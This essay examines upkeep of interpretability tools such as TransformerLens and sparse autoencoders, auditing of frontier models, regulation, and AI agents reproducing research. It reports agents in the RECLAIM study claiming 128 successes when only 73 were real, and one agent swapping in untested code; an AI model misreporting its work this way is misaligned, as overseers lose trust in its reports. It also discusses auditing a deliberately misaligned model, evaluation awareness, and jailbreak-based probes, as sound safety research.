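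The researchers have some indirect evidence that the descriptions are informative. The descriptions mention testing more often when the model reads an evaluation than when it reads real users' requests, and less often when the evaluation has been rewritten to be more realistic. The researchers also repeated the rhyme experiment on Opus 4.6. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description, converted the difference between the two versions into a change in the activations at the line break, and got the model to change its rhyme about half the time. This supports the view that larger models plan at the line break, although the method isn't precise enough to control the result reliably.

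The most relevant test for auditors used a model that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. AI agents with access to a natural language autoencoder found the root cause of the misalignment more often than agents using other methods, and could do so without seeing the training data. Because the answer is known in tests like this, they could eventually be used to measure error rates. One planted fault is too few to estimate those rates, and faults that arise by accident may be harder to find.

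Error rates also need to be measured on the model under assessment, or at least a very similar one. Even Anthropic didn't fully manage this for Mythos 5.1, because all the activations analysed for the system card came from an early snapshot and the company kept training the model afterwards. The findings probably still largely apply, but later training could have removed some behaviours or added others. Another difficulty is that Fable 5.1's safeguards sometimes switch a conversation to a different model, whose activations the analysis didn't cover.

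Outsiders have a harder time establishing which model a result applies to. Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that even when inspectors use open-source tools, the public can't confirm that they tested the system people are using, or that the published transcripts are complete. Tang contrasts this with operating systems, where each component can have a hash, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if the component does. A lab could publish a hash of the weights that an auditor tested, but people would still need a way to verify that the same weights were running on the lab's servers.

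### Who answers for faults

When a tool gives a wrong number, somebody has to find the cause, fix it and tell the people who relied on it. Decode Research did this for circuit-tracer in version 0.3.1, six days after the previous release, but most volunteers don't promise to.

Even active projects can be slow to resolve problems. In the robustness tools that Owotogbe and colleagues studied, half of the closed issues and proposed changes that mentioned an API were resolved within five days, but the average was 54 days because some took much longer. An auditor with two weeks before a model's release couldn't count on a fix in time. Owotogbe and colleagues therefore advise organisations to watch for changes in the tools they depend on and to plan how to replace or support the critical ones. For an auditing organisation, that probably means employing at least one engineer who can repair the tool.

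Regulators have recently gained more power to examine this kind of evidence. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026). Martino Lena objects that providers still make many of the important judgements themselves, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy of these choices, which would make them visible without telling providers what to choose.

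The settings of an interpretability tool would fit well in such a taxonomy. For example, a regulator can learn very little from a circuit's faithfulness score without knowing which type of ablation was used.

California also has a frontier AI law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how the state implements it will matter well beyond California. Anthropic has one compliance framework for both this law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. If either regulator asked for the version and settings of each evaluation tool, the company might find it easiest to keep the same records for both.

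### Are abandoned tools blocking audits?

There seem to be no public reports of an auditor who had access to a model's internals but couldn't complete an audit because a shared tool was no longer maintained. Such a case would make the argument for maintaining shared tools much stronger. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that abandoned tools aren't stopping audits, because auditors may not publish their failed attempts, but other obstacles seem more serious for the most capable commercial models.

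Repairing interpretability libraries doesn't help an evaluator who lacks access to a model's activations. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, but it also engaged outside evaluators, including the research group METR. Its general description of their work mentions versions of the model with and without harmlessness training, but doesn't mention access to activations.

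Outsiders can't check even some results that need only prompts. The Norwegian research institute Simula compared system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because some depend on internal testing software and others on very large computing budgets or on settings that the public interface doesn't offer. Simula found similar practices at the other two companies, and thought Anthropic disclosed more in some respects. Outsiders can also lose access to a model entirely. By the time Simula published its analysis, Anthropic had shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users in response to a US export-control directive.

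An auditor who did get access would need components trained for that specific model as well as working software. To build a natural language autoencoder, for example, researchers train a full copy of the target model and a partial one. Few outside organisations could afford to do this for a frontier model. Even with a well-maintained software library, the rest would have to borrow the lab's autoencoder, and it would be hard for them to tell whether it had missed something.

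An auditor's engineers can often repair an unmaintained tool or adapt another one, as Goodfire's engineers did with SGLang, but they can't extract activations from a model that the lab keeps on its own servers.

The methods' weaknesses limit both the lab and the auditor. Better upkeep of the tools may help over time, since researchers can test and compare methods more easily when the code works. But Anthropic has working tools, full access and plenty of money, and it still can't say how often a description of Claude's activations is wrong.

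The argument that abandonment matters is strongest for open-weight models, because everyone has access to them and the state of the software therefore affects what an evaluator can do. Some evaluators, reportedly including METR and Apollo Research, already have code that relies on TransformerLens, and newer libraries may last only a few years. But circuit-tracer lacks transcoders for the largest open models, which is a more immediate obstacle than any lapse in its maintenance.

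Wider access to commercial models would make shared tools more important. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier labs. Such a team could use the lab's own software, but it would inherit the lab's bugs and choices of method. To check the lab's results independently, it would need a separate tool that worked on each company's models, and someone to fix it during the assessment. Volunteers with short grants couldn't easily guarantee that, so governments that want these inspections would probably have to pay for the software as well as the inspectors.

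## When does it not matter that a tool is abandoned?

Paying someone to maintain a tool is a waste if researchers have good reason to stop using it. Interpretability methods often disappoint, so probably not every program written for them deserves a maintainer. This argument works well for tools built for particular methods, but less well for the general software those tools run on. AI agents have also made code much easier to write, so users may be able to rebuild an abandoned tool when they need it. That depends on whether anyone can tell that the rebuilt tool works correctly.

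### The case for letting tools lapse

Researchers in a young field learn by trying methods and dropping the ones that don't work. An engineer who spends a week making an outdated method run on the newest models could have spent it on a better method. Upkeep can also keep people using a method after the evidence no longer supports it, because newcomers tend to learn whatever has working code and good tutorials.

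Maintaining most paper repositories matters less, because few people will ever run them. If a paper's finding is important, somebody will probably rebuild the experiment, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did with two well-known studies.

Early standards can also make a method harder to abandon. If a funder had paid for one standard toolkit in 2024, the developers would probably have built it around sparse autoencoders. In a progress update from that period, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale up sparse autoencoders and study their basic properties. Shared file formats and leaderboards would have made it harder for researchers to switch to other methods.

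Nick Cammarata, who started OpenAI's project to explain neurons and now works at Goodfire, thinks the field did settle on the wrong approach. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that weak early tools helped convince researchers that neurons were hopelessly tangled, and so led them to turn to sparse autoencoders. Tools can still mislead in this way. In Cammarata's recent work on language models, one tool seemed to show that a neuron for the Titanic also had unrelated jobs. The tool used only earlier words, so it missed that the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next.

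In 2023, OpenAI's project classed about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function when their positive and negative activations are counted separately. The two figures come from different models as well as different tools, and Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, it supports the worry about early standards. But it also counts against abandoning tools quickly, because researchers would have given up on tools for studying neurons because of misleading evidence, and would now want them back.

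### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

Doubts about sparse autoencoders go back at least to May 2024, when *EIS XIII*, a review of Anthropic's research, objected that Anthropic had not yet shown them to be competitive for diagnosing and debugging models. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why they were giving the method lower priority.

The researchers had tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, recognising prompts in which the user wants help to do harm. An ordinary linear probe classifies a prompt using all the numbers in an activation. The researchers compared it with probes that used only one or a few features from a sparse autoencoder. They expected these sparse probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training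 data.

They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, some with jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's refusals) that were absent from the training data. The linear probe's AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, was over 0.999. Sparse probes with five or more features did nearly as well on familiar prompts but got worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of the prediction. Training the autoencoders further on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it.

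This result alone wouldn't have made Smith and colleagues change direction. Other groups had reported disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders for probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and the successes mostly came from rather contrived tasks. Smith and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to transform the field, and speculated that the field had somewhat overinvested in them.

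Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed part of this in the comments. He argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not produce better probes, so the experiment was a poor test of whether the features were good. He saw more promise in using sparse autoencoders where nobody has data that isolates the unwanted concept. For instance, a researcher can find the gender features in a classifier that guesses people's jobs from their biographies, and switch them off. Marks conceded that simply deleting gendered words had also worked well on that task.

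The objection is reasonable, but it mostly concerns what the probing result implies about sparse autoencoders in theory. Someone who wants to detect harmful prompts should still use the linear probe. The evidence seems good enough to justify spending less effort on refining sparse autoencoders, and therefore letting some of the code for that work go unmaintained.

The same project also gave Smith and colleagues a reason to keep the tools. While comparing harmful and harmless training prompts, they noticed that one of the autoencoder's most informative features responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. They cleaned the data, which probably also helped the linear probe that later beat the sparse ones. They might have found the problem with simpler methods too, but the autoencoder let them find it quickly.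 They said explicitly that they were not committing to giving up on the method.

### What stayed useful

Both labs have since moved further towards practical problems. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues describe how the Google DeepMind team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on safety problems and measure its progress on concrete tasks. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda drew on Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet recognised when it was being tested, in which simple steering had worked better than complex methods.

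Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on breaking models down into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so people may learn less from reading their output.

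Sparse autoencoders remained in use at both companies. Smith and Nanda jointly supervised a later project that used them. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduces a new variant and calls the method "a valuable tool". In April 2026, David Chanin added a benchmark to SAELens, the library for training sparse autoencoders.

General-purpose software lost the least value. TransformerLens and NNsight can record a model's activations, as linear probes require, and change them, as steering requires, so they are as useful for these simple methods as for complex ones. Websites also adapted, and Neuronpedia, for example, now hosts several newer methods.

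Users would lose very little if the original Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its layers, were abandoned. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) announced an improved version in *Circuits Updates*, with a demonstration on Neuronpedia. Both versions use one matrix per layer, so users can swap in the new one without rewriting their code.

Old trained files can also have new uses. *Mechanist*, a 2026 paper about a system of AI agents for interpretability research, describes how the agents reused an existing sparse autoencoder for Evo2, a model trained on DNA, instead of training a new one. They searched the autoencoder's features for one related to alpha helices, a common coiled shape in proteins. When they activated it while Evo2 generated 900 DNA sequences, the predicted share of helix in the resulting proteins rose from 43.8% to 56.6%. Activating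 a random feature made no difference. These results are software predictions rather than laboratory measurements.

Older methods are also useful for checking newer ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural language autoencoders to form hypotheses about Claude, then tested those hypotheses with other interpretability techniques and different prompts.

Sparse autoencoders are scored on a standard trade-off between using few features and reconstructing the activation accurately. Code that only slightly improved those scores lost most of its value. Smith and colleagues think researchers should put much less effort into that trade-off and more into the method's basic limitations. It would matter little if a repository for one more variant went unmaintained, but the library that loads the trained autoencoders is worth keeping.

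### Tools for a few dollars

Building an interpretability tool is often "a matter of a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt", according to Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, an April post on Neuronpedia's blog. If so, a missing maintainer matters much less than it did when Lucid broke. They added that these tools are hard to find, and launched a public directory of tools, papers and replications to help.

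TransformerLens may benefit more than most tools from AI help with maintenance, because every new architecture needs an adapter. Larson is developing a tool that has Claude draft the adapter once a contributor supplies the architecture's Hugging Face name. The contributor then finishes the adapter and runs the library's tests. Larson hopes Claude might eventually do the whole job.

Zach Goldfine's MechInterp-Replication does something similar for papers. A user asks a coding agent to replicate a paper on a particular model, and the agent follows a standard procedure and submits its results to a shared repository. Goldfine, who was still learning interpretability through the ARENA course, used it on six open models to produce a draft replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts. Lin and colleagues were enthusiastic, but wanted it to save reusable code as well as data. In April nobody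 knew how reliable it was, and they hoped someone would compare its results with replications done by hand.

### How often agents get the right result

The best measurements come from machine learning in general. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) gave four AI agents the same 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading conference. For each paper, the study chose one result in advance and set how close an agent had to come to it. For one paper on vision-language models, for example, the target was an accuracy of about 79.42% on a set of satellite images. Claude Sonnet 5 then graded every run from its logs and saved files, ignoring the agent's own verdict.

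The agents reproduced the result in 73 of 400 runs, or 18%. They did better when the original researchers had released more of their materials. The strongest agent overall, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, succeeded on 41% of papers with code, data and trained weights, and on 12% of those without code. The groups contain different papers, so missing code may not explain the whole gap.

Salunkhe and colleagues also had a language model label the main problem in each run:

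| Main problem | Runs out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Sound attempt, but the result was too far from the paper's | 76 |
| Agent rewrote the method without checking it against the paper's numbers | 63 |
| Agent ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Agent measured the wrong released model or file | 38 |
| Run failed before producing a number | 31 |
| Installation or dependency failure | 24 |
| Agent never started an experiment | 13 |
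| Agent repeated a number that came with the code | 9 |

Another 28 runs have no label, and one run in the table did reproduce its result. Installation and dependencies were the main problem in only 6% of runs, compared with 11.5% for running the wrong experiment. This supports the view that agents can handle much of the work that stops people from using old code.

But the papers were less than a year old when the study came out, so their dependencies had little time to change. A Python library from 2020 would probably cause more trouble. The study also didn't test Claude, GPT or Gemini because of cost, and the best agents available would probably have reproduced more papers. Some of the 76 sound attempts may have failed to match the published results only because of random variation or different hardware.

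The original code helped the agents even when nobody was maintaining it for them. The agent ran the researchers' own main program in 58 of the 73 successful runs (79%) and 160 of the 299 failed runs (54%). A finished paper's repository may not need more commits, but it is still worth keeping complete and online.

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on interpretability research. They compared the Mechanist system with Claude Code and with AI Scientist, an earlier system for automated research. They chose 16 recent papers on nine topics, including emotion, reasoning and safety. Each system received only the claim to test, without the paper or its code, and had to design and run its own experiment.

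Three human experts and two language models scored the data, design, execution and analysis of each attempt. The experts gave Mechanist between 83.3% and 92.2% across the four areas, roughly 9 to 13 points more than Claude Code. On safety papers, they gave Mechanist only 67.4% and Claude Code 48.2%. These scores measure how sound the work was, not how many claims Mechanist confirmed. Wang and colleagues, who ran the evaluation, also built Mechanist.

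Mechanist's advantage came partly from a library of 32 interpretability methods with working code, instructions and notes on common failures. When one experiment called for a particular steering method, Mechanist used it, while Claude Code substituted another. Mechanist also used separate data to choose the strength of its interventions, while Claude Code picked a fixed value. Agents seem to benefit from well-kept shared tools for much the same reasons that people do, so someone will have to keep those 32 methods working.

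### The cost of checking

An agent's own report is a poor guide to whether its code works. In RECLAIM, agents reported 128 successes but had only 73, so at least 55 of those reports were wrong. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes but had 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19 but had 27.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash also had mixed results with repairs. Some software packages had no ready-made version for the cluster's processors. On one paper, the agent rebuilt the missing package from source, rewrote a scoring program that ran out of memory, and checked the new version against the original. On another, it replaced the package with its own untested version, and the grader rejected the result.

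Cheap repairs change the case for paying a maintainer. Suppose again that 500 projects relying on TransformerLens would spend $250,000 a year on repairs without a maintainer, who would cost $90,000. If an agent makes each project's repairs for $5, and a researcher spends three hours checking them at $50 an hour, the total falls to:

$$500 \times (\$5 + 3 \times \$50) = \$77{,}500$$

Leaving the repairs to users is now cheaper than employing the maintainer. If checking takes four hours, leaving repairs to users costs $102,500, and employing the maintainer is cheaper again. Almost all of the cost is now checking, which a maintainer can do once for everybody. Some researchers will skip the check, which saves money but leads to more wrong results.

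Separate repairs also leave many slightly different versions in use. If two groups' rebuilt tools give different answers, someone has to work out which is right. Even if the answers match, that is only weak evidence that they are correct, because agents that run on the same model can make the same mistake. Checking the published paper may not settle the question either. Wang and colleagues credit Mechanist with discovering that a student model can pick up unsafe laboratory habits from a teacher model's answers, even after a filter has removed the unsafe ones. The teacher's starting model is Qwen3.5-9B in the main text but Qwen2.5-7B in the appendix. In the standard version of this experiment, the teacher and student start from the same base model, so anyone rebuilding it would need to know which is correct.

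A rebuilt tool therefore needs a reference whose answers people already have good reason to believe. For a TransformerLens adapter, that is the original Hugging Face model. Comparing only the predictions of the two would catch a draft from Claude that changed the model's predictions, but it would miss a hook attached to the wrong place, because reading an activation doesn't affect what the model produces.

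Sparse autoencoders are harder to check because nobody knows a language model's true features. Chanin's new benchmark for SAELens avoids this problem by using about 16,000 artificial features that are known in advance. A rebuilt training program would be suspect if it recovered these features less well than the old one. Matching the old program's results would be less conclusive, since real features may behave differently.

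### A test for a costly lapse

Abandoning a tool does no harm if nobody still needs something that only that tool can do. If people do need it, the harm depends on how many of them would have to repair or replace the tool separately, and on whether they have a trusted reference for checking the result. The harm is worst when the tool is widely used and faulty repairs or replacements appear to work.

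By this test, it mostly didn't matter that OpenAI abandoned its code for explaining neurons. EleutherAI soon offered a much cheaper method for the units most researchers had moved on to, and Neuronpedia kept a modified version of OpenAI's code running for anyone who still wanted it. OpenAI had also published its explanations of GPT-2's neurons, so anyone who rebuilds the tool can compare results. People who struggled with the broken notebooks did lose some time. If Cammarata is right about neurons, more researchers will want to explain them, but they would probably want a better tool than the 2023 one anyway.

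TransformerLens would be a serious loss if Larson left and nobody took over. Hundreds of public projects use it, as do courses and newer libraries such as CircuitKIT. NNsight can do much of the same work, but moving an experiment there means rewriting it and possibly changing defaults that affect the results. Agents could make most of the repairs to TransformerLens. Comparing its outputs with those of Hugging Face's models would reveal wrong predictions, but not every misplaced hook or change in how the library processes weights, so each project would have to check for those itself. The loss would mostly affect people studying new models, because researchers who only rerun old experiments with pinned versions would hardly notice.
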